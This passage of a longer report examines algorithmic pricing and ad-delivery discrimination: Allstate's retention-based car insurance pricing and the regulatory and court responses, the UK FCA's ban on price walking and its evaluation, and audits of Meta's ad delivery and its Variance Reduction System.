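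The outcome would then depend on whether The Princeton Review could justify the price gap. In *CHEZ* the court refused to let the electricity company rely on "common knowledge" that tampering was widespread. Without figures, The Princeton Review's remark that virtually everything costs more in New York would probably not be enough either. If it could document higher pay for tutors, it could fairly easily defend the part of the gap that covered this pay.

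The part of the price gap due to weak competition would be harder to justify. Zuiderveen Borgesius finds no ruling that accepts higher profit as a legitimate aim. EU law recognizes a freedom to conduct a business, which supports the company's case, but the court has refused to let governments justify discrimination by the need to save money. Even if a judge accepted the aim, the company would have to show that it couldn't achieve it with a less harmful pricing scheme, which would be difficult if competitors charged one national price. The judge would also weigh the size of the gap and how much customers needed the product. The higher prices in rich areas would raise no issue under the directive, because it doesn't prohibit discrimination by wealth.

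Britain's Equality Act contains a similar rule, and a dispute over car insurance there offers a stronger statistical case. Citizens Advice, a charity, compared eight postcodes and found that people in those with many residents of color paid at least £280 more. It concluded that crime, deprivation, road accidents and population density could not account for the difference. Larson and colleagues had no equivalent test for tutoring prices. The charity said in *People of colour still paying £250 more on car insurance per year* that such gaps may be indirect discrimination, and it called on the regulator to act if insurers couldn't explain them.

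### The 2019 follow-up

No one seems to have repeated the 2015 study. In *Investigation Plan* (2019), Sweeney proposed repeating it and reported a few preliminary checks. By then the website seemed to infer a visitor's location from the computer's internet address, and asked for a ZIP code only once, in a pop-up. Sweeney saw different prices for the same service in two browsers on the same computer in Cambridge, Massachusetts, a difference that location can't explain. In another check, visits from internet addresses in Massachusetts and California got the same price. Sweeney couldn't tell what caused the differences, and didn't compare any prices with census data. In December 2025 the company's FAQ still described four regional prices for tutoring, with about 75 percent of the country at the lowest.

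## Insurance prices based on how likely a customer is to leave

In the United States, a tutoring company can legally charge more where its customers have few alternatives, but a car insurer generally can't. Nearly every state requires drivers to buy insurance, and most states forbid rates that are "unfairly discriminatory", meaning that drivers with similar risks shouldn't pay different prices.

*Price optimization* means adjusting a premium for reasons other than risk, usually the chance that the customer will switch insurers. Suppose two drivers are equally likely to crash, but one compares quotes every year and the other renews without checking other prices. An insurer that can predict this can charge the second driver more. The Markup, a nonprofit news organization, cites a 2013 survey in which 45 percent of executives and pricing specialists at large North American insurers said they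 used price optimization. The survey came from Earnix, which sells price optimization software.

Reluctance to switch can stand in for a protected characteristic, even though it isn't one itself. Daniel Schwarcz, who has written about proxies with Prince, gave The Markup the example of someone with cancer who buys the first policy on offer because they have no time to shop around.

### Allstate's Maryland filing

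American insurers submit their pricing rules to state regulators. In 2013 Allstate asked Maryland to approve new rules for about 93,000 customers. After the regulator asked questions, Allstate added three six-month prices for each policy. The *current premium* was what the customer already paid, under an older risk model. The *indicated premium* was what the policy should cost according to a newer model, which Allstate considered more accurate. The *selected premium* was what Allstate proposed to charge. Allstate described it as the result of an "iterative process" with constraints for "policyholder disruption and business considerations".

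For some customers, the current and indicated premiums differed by thousands of dollars. Allstate feared that sudden jumps would drive people away, so it planned to move each customer's premium only part of the way to the indicated one. To decide how far, it used two *retention models*. One estimated the chance that a customer would renew after getting a renewal letter, and the other the chance of leaving partway through a policy. Their dozens of inputs included the drivers' ages, the number of women on the policy, the payment method and the current premium.

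Allstate then had to turn its selected prices into a formula it could file. It divided customers into *micro-segments* by territory, the gender and birth date of the oldest driver, and the number of years with a previous insurer. A table 1,101 pages long gave each micro-segment a multiplier, which Allstate called Complementary Group Rating. The company calculated the multiplier backward from the price it had already selected:

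multiplier = (selected premium − fixed expenses and other charges) ÷ the part of the ordinary premium that the multiplier applies to.

For example, if the ordinary formula gives $950 plus $50 in fixed expenses, and Allstate wants to charge $900, the multiplier is ($900 − $50) ÷ $950, or about 0.89.

This table uses birth date and gender as keys for looking up a price. Allstate had called the four characteristics "arbitrary" in a phone call, according to a question from Colorado's regulator that Allstate (2016) reprinted with its answer. Someone who checked only whether those four were lawful would learn nothing about the retention models, which Allstate had used at an earlier step.

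### What Allstate was maximizing

In a later letter to Georgia's regulator, Allstate (2019) wrote that it chose these factors to "maximize the overall retention of the book", meaning the share of all its customers who stay. It denied looking for the largest increase that each customer would tolerate. Lynch (2016), an actuary whom Allstate had asked to review the plan, argued that the plan might not be price optimization because it maximized retention rather than price.

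But an insurer that maximizes retention while meeting a revenue target will still charge loyal customers more. Suppose it has 100 loyal customers and 100 who shop around. They all pay $1,000, and the new risk model puts them all at $1,100. The insurer needs to raise its average price by 5 percent. Each 1 percent increase drives away one shopper in 100, but only one loyal customer in 500.

| Increase for loyal customers | Increase for shoppers | Loyal customers lost | Shoppers lost | Total lost |
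|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| 10% | 0% | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The second plan keeps more customers, so a system with this objective would choose it and charge two groups with the same risk $1,100 and $1,000. The same reasoning applies to discounts, since giving one to somebody who would have stayed anyway doesn't improve retention.

Allstate (2015) came close to conceding this in a letter to Louisiana. Asked about two customers who differ only in how much they shop around, it wrote that "the less elastic customer may be selected to increase by more". Allstate justified this by saying that retaining customers saves money. In its example, selling a new policy costs 15 percent of the premium and renewing one costs 5 percent, so raising the share of renewals from 90 to 92 percent lowers average expenses from 6.0 to 5.8 percent of premiums. This saving doesn't explain why the customers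 most likely to renew should pay more than others with the same risk.

### What 92,000 policies revealed

In 2020 The Markup and Consumer Reports published an analysis of the Maryland prices. They started with 92,792 policies and dropped 70 whose ZIP codes they couldn't match to census data. They then used a regression to predict each policy's selected premium from its current and indicated premiums. The predictions were close for most customers but not for one cluster, whose increases were much larger than other customers'. The policies fell into three groups.

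| Proposed change | Policies | Share | What the new risk model called for |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change, or a discount of up to 0.5% | 48,700 | 52.5% | A discount, with a median of $150 |
| Increase of up to about 5% | 42,191 | 45.5% | An increase, with a median of 21.8% |
| Increase of 9.5% to 20% | 1,831 | 2.0% | An increase of at least $381 |

The two groups with increases differed mainly in how much they already paid. Everyone in the third group had a current premium of at least $1,883.97, more than double the median of $860.49. Allstate capped the rise at 5.02 percent for customers below that premium, while customers above it who were due an increase of at least $381 faced a rise of up to 20 percent. But 200 customers who met both conditions for a large increase got a small one.

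The Markup illustrates this with two 32-year-old men in Prince George's County. One paid $2,617.42 and the other $814.48, and their premiums would have had to rise by 21.7 percent and 21.8 percent, respectively, to reach their indicated premiums. Allstate proposed to raise the first man's premium by 20 percent, or $522.45, and the second man's by 4.8 percent, or $39.17.

The new model rated the two men as different risks, with indicated premiums of about $3,185 for one and about $992 for the other. They would have been treated unequally because the first would have paid about 99 percent of his indicated premium and the second about 86 percent.

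The withheld discounts left prices much further from risk. One customer paid $6,149.75 for a policy that the new model priced at $1,795.52, and Allstate proposed to lower the price by $5.83. Even at the maximum discount of half a percent every six months, a customer due 20 percent off would have waited about 22 years for the full discount, unless Allstate later changed the limit.

The analysts also trained a decision tree, a program that sorts cases using a short series of yes-or-no questions. Its inputs were the current premium, the gap between the current and indicated premiums, the driver's age, gender and years with a previous insurer, and the income and racial makeup of the area. After training on 80 percent of the policies, the tree put 99.69 percent of the rest in the correct group.

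That figure is less impressive than it sounds because the tree predicted only the group, not the price. Allstate almost always kept the selected premium between the other two, so the sign of the gap between those two was enough to tell discounts from increases. The rare large increases were harder to predict, and the tree found 356 of the 366 in the test data.

The tree reproduces the result of Allstate's process but doesn't show how the retention models produced it. Two flat caps and a dollar threshold look more like constraints people wrote than the output of a model with dozens of inputs. Allstate told Louisiana that its 20 percent ceiling there was a "business constraint" it could change. People may therefore have made the most important choice, perhaps after learning from the models that customers with expensive policies rarely leave.

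The Markup warned that Allstate's models in other states might work differently. But a table in the company's letter to Louisiana shows a similar split. Of the roughly 10,900 customers there who were due increases of 20 to 25 percent, 77 percent would have gotten increases of 5 percent or less, and 17 percent increases of between 15 and 20 percent. The table doesn't show what distinguished the two groups.

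### Who would have paid more

Policies whose oldest driver was between 41 and 62 received a disproportionate share of the large increases. So did policies whose oldest driver was a man, and those in ZIP codes where at least 75 percent of residents were nonwhite. Customers aged 63 and over lost the most from the limit on discounts. By the new model's estimate, 70.8 percent of them were paying too much, by a median of $163.79, but Allstate offered them a median discount of $1.64.

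The Markup thinks the age pattern probably arose because middle-aged customers had the highest current premiums. The filing left out the number of drivers on each policy, so a large premium may cover a couple with a teenager and three cars. The racial finding applies to ZIP codes, not individual customers, as in ProPublica's study of The Princeton Review. The analysts also tested each characteristic separately, so they can't tell whether an area's racial makeup mattered among people with the same current premium. If it didn't, the old price itself was the proxy, and groups that already paid more would have gotten the larger increases.

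### Allstate's defense

Allstate told Georgia that it would use only variables that state law permitted. The Markup compares this assurance to asking an inspector to approve a house because every brick in it meets the building code. Rich Piazza, chief actuary at Louisiana's insurance department, told The Markup that the individual variables concerned him less than the decision to charge people more if they were unlikely to leave, which he said was "not cost-based."

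In other states, Allstate also said that its changes were revenue-neutral, meaning that increases and decreases canceled out. Such changes don't raise the total that customers pay, but the company can still charge loyal customers more to hold down the price for everyone else. The claim wouldn't hold in Maryland, where all the discounts came to about $120,000 over six months, while the 1,831 large increases alone came to more than $320,000.

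Allstate (2014) made a better argument in a letter to Michigan, saying that the multiplier could never raise a premium above the indicated level. This seems right, apart from rounding, and it means that even customers with 20 percent increases would have paid no more than the new model's estimate of their risk. But the limit didn't help customers who were already paying more than the indicated premium. For them, any price between the current and indicated premiums counted as "actuarially sound", and for the customer paying $6,149.75 that range was more than $4,300 wide. Consumer Federation of America's *Letter to WI Commissioner Ted Nickel Addressing Allstate Claims of Price Optimization* (2015) called the claim that Allstate's rates remained tied to risk "demonstrably false".

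In the Michigan letter, Allstate also promised to charge identical risks the same price. But that promise protects nobody if no two customers are identical, and Allstate told Louisiana that it had looked for identical risks and found none, because its models distinguished so many possible combinations of characteristics.

### How the states and the courts responded

Maryland rejected the plan in May 2014, and it never took effect there. Geoffrey Cabin, a Maryland regulator, wrote that Allstate's limits on price increases did not treat customers with similar risk characteristics equally. Florida and Georgia also objected to their versions of the plan, and Allstate withdrew the plan in Louisiana and Rhode Island after regulators asked questions. Utah and Colorado said they had made Allstate remove the retention models.

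In 2015 the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, whose members are the state regulators, adopted a paper on price optimization. The paper recommended that states treat some adjustments to risk-based rates as unfairly discriminatory, as quoted in a letter from Consumer Reports to regulators (2020). Its examples included adjusting an individual's rate for retention, meaning how likely the customer is to stay. By 2020 at least 18 states and Washington, D.C., had publicly prohibited price optimization, but Allstate's plans in at least ten states, including Missouri and Arkansas, still mentioned a retention model. Missouri's regulator had published a definition of price optimization, which Allstate quoted to argue that its plan didn't qualify. In Arkansas, a spokesperson said the law barred only grouping customers by race, color, creed or national origin.

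Customers in Texas sued Allstate, alleging that it had used more than 900 million micro-segments to charge people according to their tolerance for price increases. They lost in March 2026, when the Fifth Circuit applied the *filed-rate doctrine* in *Shannon v. The Allstate Corporation*. Under this doctrine, customers can't challenge in court a rate that a company has filed with its regulator and the regulator has accepted. The customers argued that the retention model was secret. The court answered that Allstate had filed the rating systems derived from the model, and that Texas had not disapproved them. The court did not decide whether the prices were discriminatory.

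California limits which factors insurers can use to set prices, so a dispute there concerned the values Allstate had assigned to the permitted factors. The Markup's *Newly Public Documents Allege Allstate Overcharged Loyal California Customers $1 billion* describes testimony by a state actuary that Allstate gave unduly small discounts to drivers with more than 39 years of experience, a group unlikely to shop around. Nearly everyone in that group is over 50, which makes experience a close proxy for age. An expert for a consumer group put the total overcharge at about $1 billion. Allstate denied ever using price optimization in California.

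Allstate settled a related class action for $25 million in 2024 without admitting wrongdoing, according to *Federal Court Approves $25 Million Class Action Settlement Regarding Allstate Auto Insurance* (2024) by Tycko & Zavareei, a law firm that represented the customers. The firm said the settlement covered more than 1.2 million policyholders and barred Allstate from using price optimization for car insurance in California. Top Class Actions estimated the payment at $12.40 per person.

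### Regulatory filings as a means of detection

Unlike an audit study, a filing can include a company's own cost figures. The Maryland filing listed the insurer's estimate of each customer's risk next to the price it wanted to charge, and Allstate stated its objective in letters to regulators.

The Markup and Consumer Reports reviewed hundreds of Allstate filings and found customer-level prices in only one, because Maryland's regulators had asked for more than the company first provided. Insurers often mark the details of their models as trade secrets. New Mexico had approved an Allstate filing without review, as it normally did, and its officials did not know whether the company was using a retention model there. "Heck, we don't even know half the models' names," said Piazza. Some regulators now ask insurers for statistical tests of their models, which would make oversight depend less on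 regulators knowing what to ask.

A regulator's rejection of a pricing plan can be hard to find. Maryland's public database lists Allstate's plan as "withdrawn", and when Sankin, a reporter for The Markup, requested the denial letter, the state said it had no such document (*Allstate Rate Filing Decision Letters*, Sankin, 2019). The state eventually supplied a copy after Sankin gave the letter's date and the names of people who had received it. In February 2015, nine months after the denial, Allstate told Louisiana that no state had disapproved the plan. These gaps matter more after the Texas ruling, because a regulator's failure to object can now block customers from suing over a model that the regulator may not have understood.

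### Britain's ban on price walking

British insurers attracted customers with a cheap first year and then raised the price at each renewal, so loyal customers paid more. This practice is called *price walking*. In 2020 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates insurers, reported that most firms used complex techniques to identify the customers least likely to switch and factored this into their prices. Some also made it hard to leave, for example by requiring customers to phone to cancel automatic renewal.

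The FCA estimated that ending price walking would save home and motor insurance customers £4.2 billion over ten years, including £2.5 billion for motor customers. Since January 1, 2022, an insurer may not offer a customer a higher price to renew than it would offer the same person as a new customer. The rule compares these two prices, both of which the insurer can calculate. Unlike New York's ban on personalized pricing, it doesn't restrict which data a company can use.

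Chan, Maxwell and colleagues (2025), in *An evaluation of our General Insurance Pricing Practices (GIPP) remedies*, studied the results. The authors are FCA economists, so the regulator was assessing its own rule, though with data that few outsiders could get. They collected a sample of about 10 percent of customers from 16 home insurers and 13 motor insurers, covering early 2019 to early 2024. These are the average prices they found, without adjustment for inflation:

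| | 2019–2021 | 2022–early 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Home, new customers | £176.64 | £222.36 |
| Home, existing customers | £272.02 | £271.53 |
| Motor, new customers | £458.24 | £569.38 |
| Motor, existing customers | £437.48 | £460.19 |

In home insurance, the extra amount that existing customers paid fell from £95.38 to £49.17. Almost all of the change came from higher prices for new customers. Existing customers still gained in real terms, because their average price stayed flat during high inflation.

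New motor insurance customers paid £20.76 more than existing ones before the rule and £109.19 more after it. The FCA counts this wider gap as a success because long-standing customers are much safer on average, so they were overpaying for their risk when they paid about the same as new customers. The economists checked this by comparing insurers' expected margins, the part of the price left after expected claims. Margins rose steeply with each year a customer stayed before the rule, and much less after it. But several insurers changed how they estimated claims during the period, which makes the comparison less exact.

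### Did average prices fall?

Inflation and the pandemic also affected prices, so comparing average prices before and after 2022 can't isolate the rule's effect. The rule applied to all insurers, so the economists had no exempt insurers to compare them with. But some insurers had done more price walking than others, so the economists used a *continuous difference-in-differences* design. They grouped policies by insurer, intermediary, sales channel and type of cover, and measured how much the margin in each group had risen per year of loyalty before 2022. Then they tested whether average prices changed differently in the groups with more price walking. If prices rose by £40 in groups with heavy price walking and by £50 in otherwise similar groups with almost none, the method would attribute the £10 difference to the rule.

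The method assumes that without the rule, prices in all the groups would have followed the same trend, and the economists found strong evidence that they had done so before 2022. The method can't detect an effect that was the same for every group, such as a general increase in competition.

They estimated that the rule cut the average motor premium by £6.63 (range £0.68 to £12.59). Across 27.9 million policies a year, that would save customers about £1.6 billion over ten years (range £163 million to £3.0 billion). The central estimate is well below the £2.5 billion forecast. They found no statistically significant effect on home insurance, where the FCA had expected the other £1.7 billion in savings. One possible reason is weaker competition, since the ten largest insurers have about 80 percent of the home market, compared with about 65 percent of the motor market.

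Chan and colleagues couldn't determine which customers gained from the rule. The winners may have been vulnerable people who struggled to shop around, or rich people who didn't bother. The losers may include poorer customers who used to switch every year to get the cheap introductory price. The evaluation therefore can't establish whether the rule reduced any disparity by age or race.

Small insurers initially spent an average of £5.0 million on complying, more than the forecast £2.2 million, while large insurers spent £6.3 million, less than the forecast £9.4 million. Annual costs were £0.8 million for small insurers and £1.2 million for large ones, both above forecast. Only nine home insurers and six motor insurers answered these voluntary questions, and those with high costs may have been more likely to reply.

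### Remaining breaches and thinner cover

The FCA still finds breaches. Most were technical errors, such as a system failing to carry a change in a customer's details into the renewal price. A few came from firms misunderstanding the rule, and the FCA found no evidence that those firms avoided it deliberately.

Some of the remaining difference in margins is legal. Customers who pick a policy for reasons other than price tend to stay longer. The rule stops an insurer from waiting to see who stays and then charging them more, but an insurer that can predict on the first day who will stay may still charge them a higher margin from the first year. It has to offer that higher price while the customer may be comparing quotes, and price comparison websites accounted for 66 percent of motor policies in the later period.

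Critics also say that insurers made up for lost revenue by selling policies that cover less. The comparison site Go.Compare reported that the number of "essentials" car policies, which have lower prices and less cover, had almost tripled since the rule began. An insurer could attract new customers with a low price on such a policy while keeping prices high on its older product. It could also price one brand low until it has enough customers, then raise everyone's price and start again with another brand. Both strategies can satisfy the rule because new and existing customers of the same product or brand get the same price.

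The FCA says it looked for this "hollowing out" and didn't find it. The share of policies that included common features, such as legal cover or a hire car, barely changed, and average payouts were stable. Limits on home insurance payouts rose for most customers, but motor customers had to pay more of each claim themselves. Chan and colleagues call the overall evidence on quality inconclusive. They also acknowledge that a quarter of the insurers in their sample sold no essentials policies up to 2024 and two others had sold them before the rule, so the trend that Go.Compare reported could easily be missing from their sample. Rising living costs could also have increased demand for cheap policies. The FCA says it will judge suspicious brands and product tiers case by case.

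## Facebook's choice of who sees an advertisement

Allstate controlled every step between its retention models and its customers' premiums, but a company that advertises on Facebook shares the decisions about who sees its ad with the platform. The advertiser does the *targeting*, specifying who is eligible to see the ad, such as all adults in the United States. It also supplies the *creative* (the text, headline and image), a budget, and an objective such as views, clicks or sales. A $20 budget can't reach every adult in the country, so Facebook's software selects which of them see the ad, a step called *delivery*.

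### How an ad wins the auction

Each time Facebook has room to show someone an ad, it holds an auction among the ads for which that person is eligible. The highest bid doesn't always win. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula for ranking the ads as

total value = bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score.

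The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that this person will do what the advertiser wants, such as click the ad. Advertisers usually set a budget and let Facebook bid for them, so Facebook's software controls all three terms.

Suppose an employer bids $2 per click for a job ad, and the software predicts that men have a 2.1 percent chance of clicking and women a 1.9 percent chance. Showing the ad to a man is then worth 4.2 cents, and showing it to a woman is worth 3.8 cents. If the only rival ad is worth 4 cents for everyone, and the quality scores are equal, every man sees the job ad and no woman does. In practice rival bids vary, which softens the effect, but a small difference in predictions can still produce a much larger difference in who sees the ad.

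### Changing the ad and keeping the audience

If 60 percent of an ad's viewers are men, that alone is little evidence about Facebook's predictions, because more men may have been online that day or other advertisers may have been outbidding this one for women. *Discrimination through optimization* (Ali, Korolova and colleagues, 2019) controlled for both possibilities by running different ads at the same time, with the same budget and the same eligible audience. If one such ad reaches mostly men and another mostly women, the difference comes from something in the ads. The price audits by Hannak and colleagues had instead varied the user and compared what a website showed.

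The researchers spent more than $8,500 as ordinary Facebook advertisers. In one experiment, they advertised a bodybuilding site and a cosmetics site to adults of any gender. When the ads had a blank image and no text, men made up 48 percent of the bodybuilding ad's audience and 40 percent of the cosmetics ad's, a gap that only the link could explain. Adding the text and headline changed little, but with the images added, the bodybuilding ad's audience was on average more than 75 percent men and the cosmetics ad's was more than 90 percent women.

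An advertiser's budget also affects who sees an ad. The researchers ran the same ad with daily limits from $1 to $50. With very low budgets, more than 55 percent of the people reached were men, and with high budgets fewer than 45 percent were. Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker had earlier found that their ads for science careers reached more men, even though women were more likely to click. They suggested that other advertisers pay more to reach women. If so, an advertiser with a small budget will lose more of the auctions for women. The experiment fits that explanation, although the researchers couldn't see the rival bids. An employer with little money could therefore reach proportionally fewer women even if Facebook made no predictions about who would click.

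### Images that only software could see

The bodybuilding result has two possible explanations. Men may have clicked on the first few showings more than women did, and the software adjusted to those clicks. Or the software may have predicted from the image who would respond, before anyone clicked.

The timing suggests that the gap came from prediction, because it was present from the start of each ad's run. When the researchers swapped the two images after six and a half hours, the gender proportions reversed within an hour, although men's and women's click rates did not change significantly.

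Another experiment removed viewers' reactions to the images. The researchers took five images likely to appeal to men and five likely to appeal to women, and made a 98 percent transparent copy of each. Every copy looked like a white square to a person, but the file still contained the picture. They ran advertisements with the visible images, the transparent copies and truly blank images, all with the same text and links.

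Among all American users, the audience for the transparent "male" images was about 58 percent men, and the audience for the transparent "female" images was about 44 percent men. The visible originals reached roughly the same mix of people. Viewers couldn't have reacted differently to white squares that looked the same, so Facebook's software must have read the image files and steered the ads accordingly. The experiment rules out only reactions to these ads, so the software's predictions may still have come from how people reacted to earlier ones.

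The researchers also used a different advertising objective here, called Reach, because Facebook adjusted the contrast under the click objective and made the hidden pictures visible. The software chose viewers based on the image even though the researchers had not asked it for clicks.

### Job and housing ads

Facebook didn't tell advertisers the race of the people who saw an ad, but it did report how many lived in each media market, a group of counties that get similar television stations. Ali and colleagues used these counts to infer race. They used North Carolina's public voter records, which list each voter's race, to upload an audience of white voters from two markets, including Raleigh–Durham, and Black voters from four others, including Charlotte. Location then served as a near-perfect proxy for race, since someone who saw the ad in Raleigh–Durham was presumably white. About 10 percent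 of deliveries fell outside the six markets, and those viewers' race remained unknown.

The researchers then advertised 11 kinds of jobs, linking to real listings. They ran each ad with five images, four showing a person with a different combination of race and gender and one showing nobody. The audience for the lumberjack ads was about 90 percent men and more than 70 percent white. The audience for the janitor ads was more than 65 percent women and more than 75 percent Black. Ads for supermarket cashiers reached an audience that was 85 percent women, and ads for taxi drivers reached one that was 75 percent Black.

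The racial figures for jobs are weaker evidence than the gender figures. All the white voters came from one set of markets and all the Black voters from another, so if people around Raleigh–Durham had a local reason to click on lumber jobs, the effect would look like a racial difference. The researchers ran each housing ad a second time with the races swapped between the markets, but they ran the job ads with only one arrangement. A later audit of college ads used both arrangements and found similar results, which makes a purely local explanation less likely.

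The audiences for the housing ads differed little by gender but clearly by race. An ad for luxury rentals reached an audience that was an estimated 27 percent white, compared with 49 percent for an ad for cheap houses to buy. A neutral ad that linked to Google reached about the same racial mix as the luxury rentals, so by that baseline the ad for cheap houses had the unusual audience. Comparing each ad with 50 percent would have suggested instead that the luxury rental ad had the unusual audience.

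These results come from the researchers' own ads, and real employers' ads for lumberjacks might reach different people. The experiments also don't show which facts about users the software used. Facebook users state their own gender, so the software may not have needed a proxy for it, but Facebook inferred their race instead of asking. Meta, Facebook's parent company, has since acknowledged that people's interests and activity can affect how ads are distributed among demographic groups.

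### Why limits on targeting were not enough

American law prohibits discrimination in advertising housing, jobs and credit. In 2016, ProPublica revealed that Facebook let housing advertisers exclude Black users. In 2019, the company settled several lawsuits by agreeing to stop advertisers from targeting housing, job and credit ads by age, gender or ZIP code. The settlements didn't limit the predictions Facebook itself used to choose who saw an ad.

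The change may even have given those predictions more influence, because an advertiser who can't narrow the audience leaves more of the choice to the platform. In the experiment with transparent images, the gap between the "male" and "female" images was about 14 percentage points among all American users, but only about 4 points in a much smaller audience.

In one of those lawsuits, Facebook argued that its advertisers were "wholly responsible for deciding where, how, and when to publish their ads". Ali and colleagues call this misleading. That seems right for delivery, because an employer who asked for an audience of both sexes and got one that was 90 percent men didn't decide who saw the ad.

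### The settlement and the Variance Reduction System

In June 2022 the Justice Department sued Meta under the Fair Housing Act and announced a settlement the same day. The complaint alleged that Meta discriminated in housing ads by seven characteristics, including race, sex and disability, and that its delivery algorithms relied partly on protected characteristics themselves. According to the Justice Department's summary of the case, Meta paid $115,054, the maximum civil penalty under the act. Meta also agreed to build the Variance Reduction System (VRS), which changes how ads are delivered. Because the case settled, no court decided whether the delivery algorithms had broken the law.

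VRS compares two sets of people. The *eligible audience* is everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and has recently seen any ad on Meta's platforms. The *actual audience* is the people who have seen this ad. For each audience, the system works out what share of impressions, meaning showings of an ad, went to each group. It then calculates

variance = ½ × Σ |eligible share − delivered share|, with the sum running over the groups.

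If men and women each account for half of the eligible impressions, but 90 percent of an ad's impressions go to men, the variance is ½ × (0.4 + 0.4) = 0.4. Four in ten of the ad's impressions would have to go to women instead of men to match the eligible audience. The system does the same calculation for race, using the groups Black, Hispanic, white and other. Meta estimates race from surnames and ZIP codes, and adds random noise to the counts to protect privacy.

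When the shares diverge, VRS applies a multiplier that raises or lowers the advertiser's bid for each potential viewer. The software that chooses the direction receives a numerical summary of the viewer and the latest variance, but not the viewer's race or gender. It has learned which adjustments tend to reduce the variance. This can work only if the summary carries information about race and gender, so the remedy also depends on proxies.

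VRS keeps the predictions about who will click and offsets them by changing the bid. In the earlier example, raising the bid for women from $2 to $2.20 makes the job ad worth 4.18 cents for a woman, enough to beat the rival ad. Lowering the bid for men to $1.90 makes it worth 3.99 cents for a man, so it loses. Either change alone treats men and women alike, but raising the women's bid shows the ad to everyone, while lowering the men's bid shows it to nobody.

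In January 2023 the Justice Department announced that it and Meta had agreed on targets for the system. For housing ads with at least 1,000 impressions, the variance had to be no more than 10 percent by gender for 91.7 percent of ads and by race for 81 percent of ads. Guidehouse, a consulting firm, checks compliance. Meta pays Guidehouse and supplies the totals that Guidehouse uses to recalculate the results.

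### What the 2025 evaluation found

Imana and colleagues pointed out that these targets count impressions instead of people. If the eligible audience is half men and half women, an ad shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman has zero variance by gender. The benchmark similarly gives more weight to people who have recently seen many ads. Ebadolahi (2025), in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, an explainer based on the evaluation, recommends a goal that doesn't depend on past delivery. She also notes that VRS covers only race and gender, which leaves out most of the characteristics in the government's complaint.

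Second, Meta can meet the targets by *leveling down*, which means showing an ad to fewer people in the favored group without showing it to more people in the other.

Third, an ad with 1,000 impressions counts as much as an ad with a million, so Meta could meet the targets on small ads and leave the biggest ones unchanged. To estimate how much this might matter, the researchers used public data on about 33,000 political ads with 1.3 billion impressions. The race target lets 19 percent of ads exceed the limit. If those were the largest ads, they would account for 78.9 percent of all impressions. The researchers had no evidence that Meta did this, and their estimate assumes that housing ads vary in size about as much as political ones.

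They also tested VRS by running the same ad twice, once labeled as a housing ad, which switches the system on, and once unlabeled. Running real housing ads without the label would have broken Meta's rules, so they used ads for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and financial services. They ran 36 pairs with a budget of $20 per ad and inferred race from media markets, as Ali and colleagues had.

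VRS did what the settlement required. In all 18 tests of race, it reduced the variance from above 10 percent to below 10 percent, and in 15 of them to below 5 percent. Variance by gender needed less correction because it was already under 5 percent without VRS in 15 of 18 tests.

One step in this calculation is partly circular. The researchers couldn't see Meta's eligible shares, so they estimated them by averaging the results of the ads that ran with VRS, and ads will usually be close to their own average. But a separate check supports the estimate. Black users made up about 43 percent of the accounts that Meta matched to the uploaded lists, nearly the same as the researchers' estimate of 42 percent.

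But with VRS on, ads reached 9.82 percent fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching 1,000 people rose by 12.02 percent. In four of six tests of the hair product ad, which went disproportionately to Black women without VRS, both groups in the comparison saw less of the ad. These are small ads, and the housing label may change other things about delivery besides VRS. Still, a system that bids more for some viewers to offset a low prediction would be expected to raise costs. In the two-ZIP-code example, the seller gave up $600 in revenue for equal treatment. Here the advertiser pays more, and people who would otherwise have seen the ad may miss it.

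Meta also applies VRS to job and credit ads, which the settlement didn't require. When the researchers labeled the hair product ad as a job or credit ad, 55 to 60 percent of its impressions went to Black users. The figure was 43 to 44 percent under the housing label and 60 to 65 percent with no label. This was only one product, but the result suggests the voluntary version is much weaker than the housing version.

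### Splitting the budget

As an alternative, Imana and colleagues divided a $20 budget into four campaigns of $5 each, for white men, white women, Black men and Black women. In most of 36 comparisons, the split campaigns reached more people in every group, at a lower cost per person, than a single $20 campaign under VRS. The method is also easier to understand, because the advertiser knows how much is spent on reaching each group.

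The researchers offer this as proof that a cheaper approach exists, not as a finished solution. Equal budgets don't guarantee equal audiences, and the number of campaigns multiplies with each added characteristic. Most advertisers don't know the race of the people they want to reach, so Meta would have to split them using its own estimates. Allocating money explicitly by race could also lead to claims of disparate treatment. VRS reduces that risk by keeping race and gender out of the software that adjusts each bid.

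Before the evaluation appeared, Meta's vice president of civil rights wrote in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (Austin, 2023) that the system brings an ad's actual audience closer to its eligible audience, and that the outside reviewer had verified Meta's compliance. He added that the company couldn't wait for a consensus on algorithmic fairness before acting. For housing ads, the evaluation supports the claim about audiences. It doesn't contradict the claim about compliance, because its main criticism is of what the targets measure.

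### College ads

The settlement didn't cover education. *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2024) tested whether Meta's ad delivery follows an existing racial divide between American colleges. Black students make up 25 percent of enrollment at for-profit colleges but 14 percent at public ones. The researchers paired three for-profit colleges with three public ones. All six offered online, part-time degrees and admitted roughly half or more of their applicants. One pair matched Strayer University, where 79 percent of students are Black, with Colorado State University, where 7 percent are.

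Both ads in each pair targeted the same racially balanced audience. Even with neutral images, Meta showed the for-profit college's ad to relatively more Black users in all three pairs, and the difference was statistically significant in two. The gap grew when the researchers used images from the colleges' own advertising. In another test, ads for three colleges that had faced legal scrutiny over their enrollment or marketing also went to relatively more Black users than ads for public colleges did.

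An ad for a for-profit college may harm the people who see it, because graduates of some of these colleges have had poor financial outcomes, whereas the harm from a job ad usually falls on people who never see it. A college that targets everyone equally could still recruit disproportionately from one racial group. This pattern might partly reflect differences in interest, since people may prefer colleges they know through family or friends. The researchers tried to limit this effect by avoiding elite colleges and targeting people in states with no particular tie to the colleges advertised.

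Extending VRS to education ads looks technically feasible. The 2025 evaluation included ads for Colorado State and Arizona State, two of the public universities in this audit. When the researchers labeled those ads as housing, the system brought their racial variance below 10 percent.

Much of this evidence comes from one circle of researchers, as Aleksandra Korolova worked on the 2019 experiments, the education audit and the 2025 evaluation. The researchers published the data from the 2025 evaluation, and other advertisers could have repeated the tests.

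### Whether the system is still in use

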